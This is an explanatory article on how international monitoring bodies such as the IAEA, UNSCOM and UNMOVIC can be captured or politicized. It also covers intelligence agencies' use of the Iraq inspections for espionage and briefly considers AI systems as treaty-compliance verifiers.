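# Capture and Politicization of International Monitoring Bodies and AI Verifiers

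## What monitoring bodies do, and what capture and politicization mean

International monitoring bodies are organizations that states set up to check whether governments keep an agreement or obligation, usually one about weapons. Rival states rely on them because they don't trust each other's word, and their reports can feed into decisions about sanctions or war. Every government with a stake in their conclusions therefore has a reason to influence them. Capture means that a body comes to serve one party's interests instead of its mandate. Politicization means that political aims, rather than the evidence, shape how someone makes, words, times or uses a finding (the body's stated conclusion about the facts). This can happen even when the body itself remains honest.

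The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, dates from 1957. Its inspectors check that states that have renounced nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Its Director General reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, and the Board can report cases to the UN Security Council.

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM reported to the Council, and the IAEA handled Iraq's nuclear program.

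The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, began work in 1997 under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Technical Secretariat checks that members destroy the chemical weapons they have declared and do not make new ones. It reports to an Executive Council of 41 member states and to the conference of all members.

### From mandate to decision

In the textbook design, as *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) describes it, an impartial technical body gathers the evidence, and a political body of member states decides whether a violation has occurred and what to do about it. In practice, a case passes through several stages, and different people can distort it at each one.

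States write a monitoring body's mandate, and they include little detail. The IAEA Statute devotes one paragraph to handling a violation, and as of 2015 member states had not agreed on what "non-compliance" means. Findlay thinks governments say so little because they know that any procedure they spell out for others could one day apply to them. Negotiators can also limit what a body is able to detect, so that it misses violations even if nobody corrupts its inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) points out that the IAEA's older inspection system concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones.

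The inspected party (the state or company whose compliance is in question) then declares what it has. Under the nonproliferation treaties, a state declares the amount and location of all nuclear material on its territory. The obvious way to subvert this stage is to leave things out. Showing that nothing is missing from a declaration is harder than showing that a declared item exists, so *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes verification as based on declarations, with a parallel search for omissions. That search can fail for years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) recounts how Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family quarrel.

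The IAEA Statute gives inspectors the right of access at all times to all relevant places, data and people, but it also requires the agency to consult the state before designating inspectors and lets the state's officials accompany them. Under the standard safeguards agreements, a state can reject individual inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the Board. An inspected party can therefore delay a visit or object to the inspectors chosen. An opposing state can also misuse access by placing its own spies among the inspectors, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM.

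Declared sites seldom lead inspectors to hidden ones, so inspectors also need outside information. According to Baker, the IAEA receives voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the spies and satellites it lacks. Under the IAEA Statute, each member should provide whatever information would help the agency "in the judgement of the member", so each government chooses what to share. A government can therefore hand over genuine documents about a rival while withholding equally genuine ones about an ally.

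The body's staff then analyze the samples, images, accounts and tips. The Statute forbids them to take instructions from outside the agency, and members promise not to influence them. But the Statute also places the Director General under the control of the Board, which consists of governments. Pressure at this stage could come from an analyst's home government, or from a manager who decides which explanation gets more laboratory time.

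The monitoring body then states its finding, and the wording matters a great deal. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that IAEA inspectors' results go through the deputy director general for safeguards before they reach the Director General. At least two senior officials can therefore soften or sharpen a text before any government sees it. Since 2003 the agency's staff have not felt bound to use the term "non-compliance" in every case. Findlay approves, because the change leaves the verdict to the Board. It also means that readers must judge the gravity of a case from looser phrases such as "serious concerns", which an official under pressure can adjust more easily.

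Finally, a political organ decides. Most votes on the IAEA's Board need only a simple majority. By Findlay's count, the agency's staff had reported eight states to the Board by 2015 for violating their safeguards agreements. The Board declared six of them in non-compliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria), but not Egypt or South Korea. The outcome at this stage depends on the political balance among member governments as well as the evidence, and designers of such bodies should expect that.

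### Telling capture from the charge of capture

Capture happens inside a monitoring body, when its own conclusions lean toward one party. Politicization can happen entirely outside the body, for example when a minister quotes half a sentence from an honest report, or when a majority on a governing board holds the report back until releasing it suits them.

An accusation of capture or politicization does not prove that it has occurred. Governments that dislike a decision call it political, as Iran's mission did when the IAEA's Board voted in September 2026 to report Iran's case to the Security Council, according to The Express Tribune (2026). Governments on the other side praise the agency just as readily. Kitsell (2025), in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, commended its "professionalism and independence" on behalf of four Western governments while introducing a resolution on Iran. Findlay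 observes that political controversy has accompanied every non-compliance case the IAEA has handled. If the same complaint is made in every case, it does not help distinguish a captured body from a sound one.

A better test is whether the finding would change if the interests changed and the evidence stayed the same. If the same samples would have produced a milder report about a friendlier country, something besides the evidence is influencing the finding. This test is separate from whether the finding is true, since a captured body will report accurately whenever the truth benefits its patron, and an honest body can make mistakes. For example, the IAEA's failure to find secret sites under its older rules is not a sign of capture, because under those rules it would have missed any country's secret sites.

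Outsiders can seldom run the test. Suppose two rival states, Norland and Estia, belong to a treaty that bans a nerve agent. Inspectors swab a pesticide plant in Estia and find a compound that could come from the banned agent or from a legal pesticide. They report that the result is "not consistent with" Estia's declaration. Norland pays a fifth of the inspection body's budget, and the body's director wants a second term that Norland could block. Estia's government says Norland has bought the report.

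To settle it, one would have to see what the inspectors would write about identical swabs from a plant in Norland, and there are none. The nearest thing is an older case in a country friendly to Norland, where the body found the same compound and wrote only that it had "further questions". But the inspectors had reached that plant six weeks after the suspected production, took four samples where they took eleven in Estia, and had no intelligence tip to go on. Each difference gives the body's defenders an honest explanation. The laboratory sheets might decide the matter, but they also hold the plants' trade secrets, so the staff may not release them. (IAEA staff work under a similar duty.)

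People inside a monitoring body are better placed to tell whether it has been captured or politicized. They would know, for example, if a draft report became harsher overnight without new data. The public learns of such changes mainly through leaks, as in the dispute over the OPCW's report on Douma in Syria, and leakers may have interests of their own.

### Why states hand over the checking

For some treaties, governments have done all the checking themselves. When they give the job to an outside organization, they give up some control. Political scientists analyze this arrangement with principal-agent theory, a framework from economics for cases where one party (the principal) empowers another (the agent) to act for it. *Delegation under anarchy*, by Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, applies the theory to international organizations. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority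 that the principal can revoke, and agency slack as independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. The agent may shirk, or it may shift policy toward its own preferences.

They also distinguish discretion, the leeway that principals write into the job, from autonomy, the room for independent action that remains once the principals' controls are in place. Their example is the UN inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion because they could choose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But the inspectors had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results.

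A monitoring body is useful to states partly because they don't fully control it. If one government can dictate the verdict, other governments have no reason to value it above that government's own word. States therefore need a body that is independent enough to be believed but controlled enough to do its job. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less as their preferences diverge, or as voting rules become a poorer match for the real distribution of power. This is a problem for arms control, because the states whose preferences diverge most are also those that most need an outside checker.

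A slack agent follows its own preferences, whereas a captured agent may closely obey a single member or an outsider who has bypassed the principals. *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (2022), which compares sixteen UN institutions, identifies two routes to slack. Both involve staffing rules that favor the organization, combined either with wide access to third parties or with extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. Members who fear slack therefore have good reason to tighten their control over appointments. But tighter control also makes it easier for the strongest members to capture the organization, and it is hard to see how any set of rules could remove both dangers.

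### The transparency-security tradeoff

Inspection can give away secrets, which is another reason states want a third party. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns its layout. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and model it with two states. State B could arm in secret, and state A wants assurance that B is not doing so.

In each period a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ, and success reveals itself. If the effort has not yet succeeded, A detects it with probability τ, which rises as B opens up to monitoring. Cheating therefore comes to light with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). To take invented numbers, if λ is 0.1, then raising τ from 0.2 to 0.9 lifts the chance of exposure from 28 to 91 percent. B will refrain from secret cheating only if

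δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here S is how much more a deal is worth to the two sides together than its collapse, k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period. G is what B gains from arming successfully instead of being punished for a detected breach. The left side is the reward B stands to lose by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. The inequality sets a minimum value of τ below which A cannot trust B's promise.

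There is also a limit to how open B can safely be. The more A's inspectors see, the better A would do if it attacked B or out-armed it, and past some level of openness A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if the minimum openness needed to keep B from cheating does not exceed that level. In a version of the model where inspection reveals nothing militarily useful, a deal is always possible, however strongly B is tempted to cheat.

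In the early 1930s, Britain resisted inspection of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how little equipment it had. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem of inspections exposing military secrets when they negotiated the 1987 treaty abolishing their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

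Iraq found no such way. The office that concealed its weapons programs also guarded Saddam's life, so inspecting the programs meant exposing his security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this tradeoff Iraq would have had no reason to refuse the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would not have happened. That seems too strong, because they also report that Iraq meant to restart its programs once sanctions ended. This gave Iraq a reason to resist permanent inspectors even if they learned nothing about Saddam's security.

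A third party could in principle solve the problem by inspecting everywhere and telling A only whether B complies, but both sides have to trust it. A state may fear that the monitor is biased and would withhold evidence of cheating, or that an adversary has infiltrated it and is seeing what it finds. Either fear, if widely held, removes the advantage of using a third party.

### What an AI verifier is

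New technology does not automatically ease the tradeoff. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and artificial intelligence help to check treaty compliance by collecting or processing more information, but that the same information can bring a military advantage.

An AI verifier is an AI system, together with its hardware and operators, that helps check compliance with an agreement, whether on AI, warheads or nerve agents. Its least controversial job would be sifting satellite images, trade records and declarations that human staff have no time to read. It could also flag anomalies, such as a gap between what a state declares and what sensors record. Harack and colleagues note that computing power helps with verification because the known supply is finite, so the more of it a state can account for, the less remains for hidden projects, unless the state is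 making chips in secret.

If the agreement covers AI, a verifier could test models, since some evaluations run with no human input. Harack and colleagues propose running them in a data center that both sides have inspected, so that the verifying party (the state or body that wants to know whether the other complies) gets a result without seeing the model. They argue that a check which demonstrates compliance and discloses nothing else may avoid the transparency-security tradeoff altogether. The main attraction of using a machine is that its operators could in principle let it examine everything, take one answer and erase the rest, which nobody can do with a human inspector.

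The definition should include the operators because they keep much of the power to skew the result. For example, whoever sets the threshold for an alarm decides whose sites are examined further.

Judging compliance outright would be the most ambitious task for an AI verifier, and the nuclear record gives little reason to expect success. Findlay concludes that the IAEA's process cannot become "machine-like and automatic", because the hard cases are ambiguous and every definition is open to dispute when applied. For a machine to rule on such cases, someone would first have to define a violation, and the IAEA's members went decades without agreeing on a definition.

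## How inspections in Iraq were used for espionage

A monitoring body's access is valuable even to governments that have no interest in its findings. UNSCOM's inspectors could go where few foreign spies could, and in the 1990s American intelligence agencies used that access in two operations. One eavesdropped on the Iraqi units that hid weapons, and UNSCOM's leaders knew about it. In the other, American technicians reportedly hid an intelligence channel in UNSCOM's camera equipment, and UNSCOM's chairmen deny having known about it. There is much better evidence for the eavesdropping than for the hidden channel.

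### Why UNSCOM turned to intelligence services

The Security Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991 on the assumption that Iraq would declare its weapons and that inspectors would check the list and destroy what was on it. Richard Haass, then an adviser to President George H. W. Bush, recalls in the Frontline documentary *Spying on Saddam* (1999) that people expected this to take months. Iraq instead denied having a biological weapons program. In 1991 it also destroyed much of its arsenal without inviting the inspectors, so they could not confirm what was gone. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA until 1997, told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, that checking Iraq's statements turned into hide and seek.

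UNSCOM had few intelligence specialists of its own. Scott Ritter, a former Marine intelligence officer, joined in September 1991 to help set up an intelligence unit (officially the Information Assessment Unit). The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane, but the UN had no one to interpret the photographs, Ritter says in the Frontline interview *What UNSCOM Achieved*. Professional photo interpreters work for national intelligence organizations, so UNSCOM borrowed them. According to Time, Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1997, said that 40 or more countries besides the United States had contributed. Russia sent a senior KGB officer.

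In July 1992, UNSCOM had good intelligence that Iraq kept an archive of weapons documents in the agriculture ministry in Baghdad. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in, crowds pelted their cars for days, and the Security Council did nothing. The team left after a man tried to stab an inspector through a window, and the inspectors who got in weeks later found no documents. UNSCOM could no longer count on the Council to get its inspectors into sites, so it had to find out by other means what Iraq was moving and where.

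Ritter began planning in 1994 to study Iraq's concealment efforts, with help from Israeli photo interpreters. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, hesitated to authorize the inspections this would require. He told Ritter to go ahead after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995, and UNSCOM, which had previously only assessed intelligence, began to collect it.

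Collecting information required equipment and field skills that only national intelligence services had. CIA paramilitary specialists helped plan inspections and sometimes joined them. Teams of 50 to nearly 100 inspectors flew in through Bahrain, where they received briefings at an American base and reported back there on their way out. Blix thought this was a bad idea, and the IAEA did not take part in it.

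Ekeus's rule was that inspectors worked for UNSCOM and answered only to its chairman, whoever had lent them. He told Gellman (1999) of the Washington Post that as early as 1991 he had enforced it by stopping American team leaders from reporting their discoveries straight to Washington. But he could enforce it only when he found out about a violation. David Kay, an American who led early inspections of Iraq's nuclear program, calls the arrangement "a bargain with the devil" and thinks intelligence agencies were always going to use the access for their own missions, often for legitimate reasons.

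### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew of

The campaign's code name was Shake the Tree. Inspectors would arrive unannounced at a sensitive site, hoping that Iraqi security units would start moving whatever they had hidden. The U-2 photographed the movements, while inspectors on the ground recorded the units' radio traffic with scanners carried in backpacks. Time says the scanners came from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, while the Frontline documentary says they came from the CIA. British specialists deciphered the tapes, but according to Time, 99 percent of the conversations were useless.

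The best evidence of who received the results is a memo that Ekeus gave to the CIA's director, John Deutch, in September 1996. Gellman (1999) quoted it in the Washington Post on January 6, 1999. Ekeus wrote that UNSCOM had undertaken three "special collection missions" since January 1996 and complained that it still had not been able to see the data. For eight months, a member state had kept the data that UNSCOM's staff took risks in Baghdad to collect.

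In March 1998 the United States replaced the backpacks with an automated system. Time reports that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid listening devices in ordinary-looking objects. The devices sent their recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, where computers searched them for key words. Inspectors no longer had to carry incriminating scanners around Baghdad, but they also lost possession of the recordings.

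Ritter gives the harshest account of this stage. In *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen, 1999), he says that Washington allowed only foreigners with American security clearances to operate the system, and that Britain withdrew its staff when the Americans would not explain how they planned to use the data. An Australian specialist took over in July 1998. Within weeks he told Ritter that the volume of data was very high, that nobody had told him whether any of it was useful, and that the operation went beyond UNSCOM's job. These details come from Ritter alone. Newspapers at the time disagreed about how many agents had installed the system and which agency had sent them.

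The Clinton administration confirmed the eavesdropping in January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, officials said they had installed the equipment at UNSCOM's request. They said they had given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the part of what they intercepted that was relevant to disarmament and had kept the rest.

Officials disagreed about the purpose of UNSCOM's work. Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied or helped others spy. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, denied that the United States had worked with anyone at UNSCOM "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) observed that Rubin's wording left room for an operation that looked for weapons and also picked up other useful secrets. Both men may have been telling the literal truth. An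 unnamed White House aide was blunter, telling Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq".

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan's own view is harder to establish. Gellman's January article cited unnamed confidants of Annan who said he had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan's spokesman replied the same day that there was "no evidence of any kind", only rumors, and that overseeing UNSCOM was the Security Council's job.

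The leak probably had a political purpose. One adviser told Gellman that Annan wanted the press to report the matter, and sources told Lippman and Goshko that people close to Annan hoped to get rid of Butler, whom Russia and China detested. Whatever the motive, the administration confirmed the eavesdropping within days.

### The December 1998 air strikes

On December 16, 1998, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of bombing to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) reports that one of the main targets on the first night was Saddam's sleeping quarters on the outskirts of Baghdad. The most serious charge against UNSCOM is that its work helped in choosing such targets.

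Ritter bases his charge that inspection information was used for targeting on a photograph that American military briefers displayed after the strikes. It showed a barracks in Tikrit that, he says, nobody outside Iraq had known about until his team inspected it. The bombs had hit the places where the commander and Saddam's bodyguards slept. Butler "strongly" doubted the inference because the Pentagon had many other sources and would hardly rely on just one to choose targets.

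American officials, again unnamed, conceded to Time that the intercepts included information that could help track Saddam's security team and supply details on possible bombing targets. One of them said it had helped "only moderately". Washington apparently did obtain information through UNSCOM that could help with targeting, but nobody has shown publicly that it determined where any particular bomb fell. Ritter's inference has some force, since a satellite could find a barracks but could hardly tell who slept in which room, although a defector or an agent could also have supplied that detail.

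### The channel hidden in the camera relays

Gellman described the other operation in the Washington Post on March 2, 1999. UNSCOM began installing video cameras at Iraqi factories and laboratories in 1993, and the system eventually covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors had to drive to the sites to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras began transmitting their pictures to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations that boosted the signal.

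American technicians built and maintained the relays. According to Gellman, they were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations that could pick up the microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These signals travel in a narrow beam from one hilltop to the next, so aircraft and satellites have trouble catching them, but a relay station on the right hill was well placed to intercept them. The engineer in charge made repeated "maintenance" trips between September 1995 and June 1996. He told UNSCOM so little about his work that its director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with him several times before Washington recalled the colonel.

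The intercepts were very useful to American military planners but almost useless to UNSCOM. One inspector said the inspectors weren't interested in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. Officials told Gellman that they had hidden the channel from both Ekeus and Butler because they didn't want their access to depend on a multinational body that might change how it operated. The CIA reportedly informed only Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters staff would not interfere. (Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls.) The officials had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but they went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely.

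Nearly all of this rests on unnamed officials and on classified documents that Gellman describes but does not reproduce. Ritter offers some support on the record. He says he once came across activity in Iraq that looked like American intelligence collection and that he believed Ekeus had not approved. He reported it to Duelfer, who advised him to stop looking into it, and he left a page-and-a-half memo about his concerns. He concedes that he "could have been all wrong". He also insisted to Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have operated in Baghdad under UNSCOM cover without his knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a secret channel unless that channel was the activity he had noticed.

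The administration's changing replies also lend some support to the reports of espionage. In January a senior official flatly denied placing American agents on UN teams, and in late February a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of espionage inside UNSCOM as useful only to Iraqi propaganda. When Gellman asked about the relays, the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to repeat the denials. Rubin would neither confirm nor deny the story, and no American official confirmed it on the record at the time.

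Ekeus did not believe it at first. He told Gellman that the relays stood in the open under Iraqi control and that Iraqi agents kept taking them apart, so they would have noticed anything that did not belong. By April 1999 he was telling Frontline that whoever ordered the operation had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". In the same program, Butler would say only that the operation would have been wrong if it happened. In July 2002 Ekeus went further on Swedish radio, where, according to BBC News' *Iraq arms teams were 'manipulated'* (2002), he accused the United States and other countries of manipulating the inspections and of trying to learn Saddam's whereabouts. In a letter to Annan that September, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq* (Aldouri, 2002), Iraq's ambassador asked him to circulate the charge to the Security Council.

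### Why Iraq could not tell inspection from spying

Iraq had for years accused UNSCOM of espionage while hiding weapons from it. Gellman concluded that both sides' accusations had been true. Even if Iraq had been acting in good faith, it would have had trouble telling inspectors from spies, because inspectors looking for weapons and spies looking for Saddam needed the same things.

In June 1996, an UNSCOM team demanded entry to sites of the Special Republican Guard, the force that protected Saddam. At the same time, the United States was backing a coup that depended on officers of that force. The inspection team included nine CIA covert operatives. Ritter says they were doing UNSCOM's work and that he has no direct evidence that they did anything else. But an Iraqi official warned him that the inspectors were serving the coup, and Ritter came to think the Iraqis might have known something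 about his team that he did not. The surprise visits, the radios and the plane overhead would have looked the same to the Iraqis whether or not the inspectors were helping the coup.

The evidence could also mislead honest inspectors. In September 1997 an UNSCOM biologist seized two briefcases from Iraqi security men at a food laboratory. The papers inside came from the "biological activity" staff of Saddam's Special Security Organization and mentioned a toxin that Iraq had once put into weapons. That night Ritter led a convoy toward the organization's offices in the presidential area of Baghdad, and Iraqi guards nearly shot him. *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (Ritter 2000) reports that the staff actually tested the food of Saddam and other senior officials for poison. The inspectors had good reason to suspect a weapons program, but by following the lead they learned who protected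 Saddam's food from poisoning.

Taking equipment apart also failed to show whether it was used for espionage. Iraq had agreed to the camera relays and, if Ekeus is right, its agents examined them regularly. A relay is supposed to contain radio gear and antennas, so one more antenna would be easy to miss. Some of UNSCOM's own technicians detected short bursts of radio transmission that coincided with U-2 flights, but they never identified the source.

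This uncertainty made Iraq's behavior harder to interpret. Guards who turned inspectors away from a palace might have been hiding weapons or protecting Saddam, whom the United States was known to want overthrown. When inspection is hard to distinguish from spying, a refusal of access is much weaker evidence of noncompliance.

### How UNSCOM ended

Iraq had already stopped the inspections before the disclosures. It banned inspections in August 1998 and routine monitoring in October, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the December strikes. Ritter blames the strikes for the final break. The United States and Britain justified them with an UNSCOM report on Iraqi obstruction that the Security Council had not yet discussed, and afterwards Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. Kay blames Iraq's conduct, but he also thinks Ritter's revelations effectively ended UNSCOM.

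The sequence of events suggests that the scandal played a more limited role. It came when UNSCOM had already left Iraq and needed the Council's support to return, and it helped the members who wanted a different body. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. In February 1999 Butler announced that he would not seek another term. A UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim, most of whose members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, then recommended monitoring at least as intrusive as before. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel also wanted UN employees to replace experts on loan from governments wherever possible.

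The Council took up that advice in Resolution 1284, adopted on December 17, 1999, with four abstentions. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff would work under UN contracts. It also offered to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated for 120 days and made progress on key disarmament tasks. Annan proposed Ekeus as chairman. The Council did not approve him, partly because Russia objected to his past at UNSCOM, and settled on Blix instead.

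### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

Blix wanted international civil servants who took instructions from the Security Council, not from any government. He moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. He avoided the confrontational style of some UNSCOM teams, which he had found needlessly humiliating to Iraq. Anyone he caught working for another agency would have to leave.

Blix's best-known rule was that intelligence could flow in but not out. In *Anticipating Inspections*, a June 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, he explained that governments supplying intelligence would get nothing in return. His impression was that UNSCOM had taken in intelligence through many channels, with different groups handling it. UNMOVIC would have a single specialist, who would receive all of it and judge it critically, because false information was almost as common as true. Only the specialist and Blix could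 see everything. Before inspectors acted on a tip, the government that supplied it would decide whether doing so might expose its source.

In practice, UNMOVIC applied the rule less strictly. Blix acknowledged in 2000 that it might have to describe to intelligence services what it was interested in, which would reveal something about what inspectors knew. He later told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had probably told those who supplied tips whether the resulting searches had found anything. He said a stricter official would have made them wait for the report to the Security Council, but he considered the flexibility reasonable.

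The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, argued that a strict rule against sharing information with governments would make inspections worse. If a government never learns what inspectors found at a site, it can't tell whether its source was reliable, and its next tip will be no better. Inspectors who find imported equipment also need to ask the supplier country about it, as they routinely did in the 1990s. The institute wanted a controlled exchange limited to the inspectors' mandate. That seems right for ordinary tips, and Blix's practice came close to it. But the limit is hard to hold when the information concerns a security service that guards both the weapons and the president, as the Shake the Tree intercepts did.

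### What the redesign cured and what it cost

UN contracts removed the open conflict of loyalties, since inspectors were no longer on loan from the governments they depended on. The move from Bahrain ended reporting at an American base. UNMOVIC could also buy commercial satellite images, which UNSCOM could not have done in the 1990s. But a contract could not prove that an inspector wasn't also working for someone else. When inspectors returned to Baghdad in November 2002, Blix could not rule out spies among them, according to a Reuters report quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

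The new design did not win Iraq's trust either. The government at first rejected UNMOVIC as UNSCOM under another name. It also disliked being offered a suspension of sanctions when Resolution 687 had promised to lift them. Blix thinks Iraq changed its mind in September 2002 mainly because of the American military build-up. UNMOVIC then got prompt access to nearly every site it asked to see. According to the Iraq Inquiry, it had about 100 inspectors by early 2003 and had carried out about 300 inspections. Because an invasion force was gathering, this access is very weak evidence of whether honest staffing alone would have persuaded Iraq to let inspectors in.

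The most serious harm was the loss of nearly four years of inspections. Neither body carried out UN weapons inspections from December 1998 until late November 2002, and UNSCOM's camera network was out of operation throughout. Ritter maintains that the monitoring from 1994 to 1998 had been good enough to show that Iraq was not rebuilding its weapons. Most of UNSCOM's staff had also left by the time Blix began hiring, taking their knowledge of Iraq's programs with them. The scandal had made it harder for UNSCOM to return and end this gap, which the redesign did not cause.

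UNMOVIC also gave up intercepting Iraqi radio traffic, which UNSCOM had regarded as necessary for catching concealment, and it still depended on tips. Some tips to inspectors were poor, and the papers on uranium from Niger that reached the IAEA in 2003 were forged. In February of that year, Blix told Prime Minister Tony Blair that intelligence leads had so far produced only one success, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*. Iraq had destroyed its weapons years earlier, so even perfect cooperation with the intelligence services would have turned up little, and the one-way rule was not to blame.

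UNMOVIC's independence from Washington made its inspectors more credible to other governments but less credible to the United States, which was preparing to invade. British officials noted a whispering campaign against Blix in the American press, and the Iraq Inquiry shows that they wanted UNMOVIC to remain independent while improving its standing with American skeptics.

The reforms did little to prevent spying through equipment. UN contracts bound the staff, and the one-way rule governed what UNMOVIC's staff passed on. Staff could follow every rule and still unknowingly install a relay station in which the member state that built it had hidden an antenna. The same problem arises whenever one side builds equipment for use on the other.

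## How outside intelligence enters IAEA findings, and how the findings are used

UNMOVIC's one-way rule limited what inspectors gave to intelligence services, but the harder disputes at the IAEA have been over the intelligence its inspectors receive. In March 2003 the agency's staff showed that papers the United States had supplied about Iraq were forged. They judged papers about Iran from several governments to be broadly credible and relied on them for part of their case. Iran now accuses the agency of serving the United States and Israel. By late November 2026, inspectors had not seen Iran's most highly enriched uranium for more than 17 months.

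### How a tip reaches the agency

*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) traces the IAEA's reliance on outside information to the discovery, after the 1991 Gulf War, that Iraq had hidden a large weapons program from the agency's inspectors. Most of this information is public, but some comes from national intelligence services. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) explains that these services also need the inspectors, because governments regard inspectors as legitimate and let them enter a site to confirm or disprove a suspicion.

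Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley both worked at the IAEA during the early years of its Iran investigation. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Jenkins quotes their account of how intelligence usually arrives. A government gives documents or electronic files to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the deputy director general for safeguards, or it invites agency officials to a closed briefing at its embassy. Very few people therefore know exactly what came in and from whom.

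The staff then have to decide whether the material is genuine. If they doubt something in a public database, they can ask the people who run it. Secret material is much harder to check. According to Hibbs, governments degrade photographs of a suspected site before handing them over, which makes the photographs harder to authenticate.

The accused state is in a worse position, because the agency has no established procedure for showing the intelligence to that state or to the Board of Governors. A state that can't see a document can't point out that the letterhead is wrong or that the official who signed it had already retired. Russia's representative, Grigory Berdennikov, objected to this in October 2014. He wanted agency staff to disclose the origin of any outside information they used and defend its credibility in open discussion at the Board.

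Rauf and Kelley propose that the IAEA borrow a procedure from the OPCW and the organization set up to enforce the nuclear test ban. An accusing state presents its evidence to an executive council of member states, and the accused state can answer it. This would be fairer to the accused, but it would also force the accuser to reveal its intelligence to other states. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, the short-notice visit that this procedure is meant to govern. Governments may have had several reasons for that, but the IAEA could well receive fewer tips if it adopted the procedure.

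### Why governments share or withhold intelligence

According to the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, a government that knows of a violation weighs two things when deciding whether to reveal it. The "incrimination benefit" is what it gains if others learn of the violation, and the "adaptation cost" is the harm it suffers when others change their behavior in response. The government faces a dilemma only if both are present. For example, releasing satellite photographs of a rival's hidden nuclear plant might bring sanctions on the rival, but every other country with a secret plant would also learn to move it underground.

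Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* describes how Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the wars in Yugoslavia, and Serbian forces then went back to the graves to remove and scatter the evidence. American officials drew a similar lesson from the Cuban Missile Crisis. A CIA study found that publishing intelligence about the Soviet missiles had damaged the agency's ability to collect more. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was lying about its nuclear weapons program but kept them secret, although its officials recognized that publicity would help stop the program.

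If a government leaves out the sensitive details, its accusation convinces few people, because governments have reasons to lie. Carnegie and Carson think an international body can help if it works as "a kind of bank vault", receiving the secret material, checking it and publishing only its conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for Yugoslavia adopted rules to protect confidential evidence, the United States supplied intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević.

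In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) assembled data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and on every known case of nuclear proliferation. They find that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The first result is to be expected, but the second deserves more caution. The IAEA changed a great deal after 1991, including in its inspection powers, and it is hard to separate the effect of better intelligence protection from the effects of the other changes. Suspected facilities are also hard to count, since the number depends partly on what intelligence services choose to reveal.

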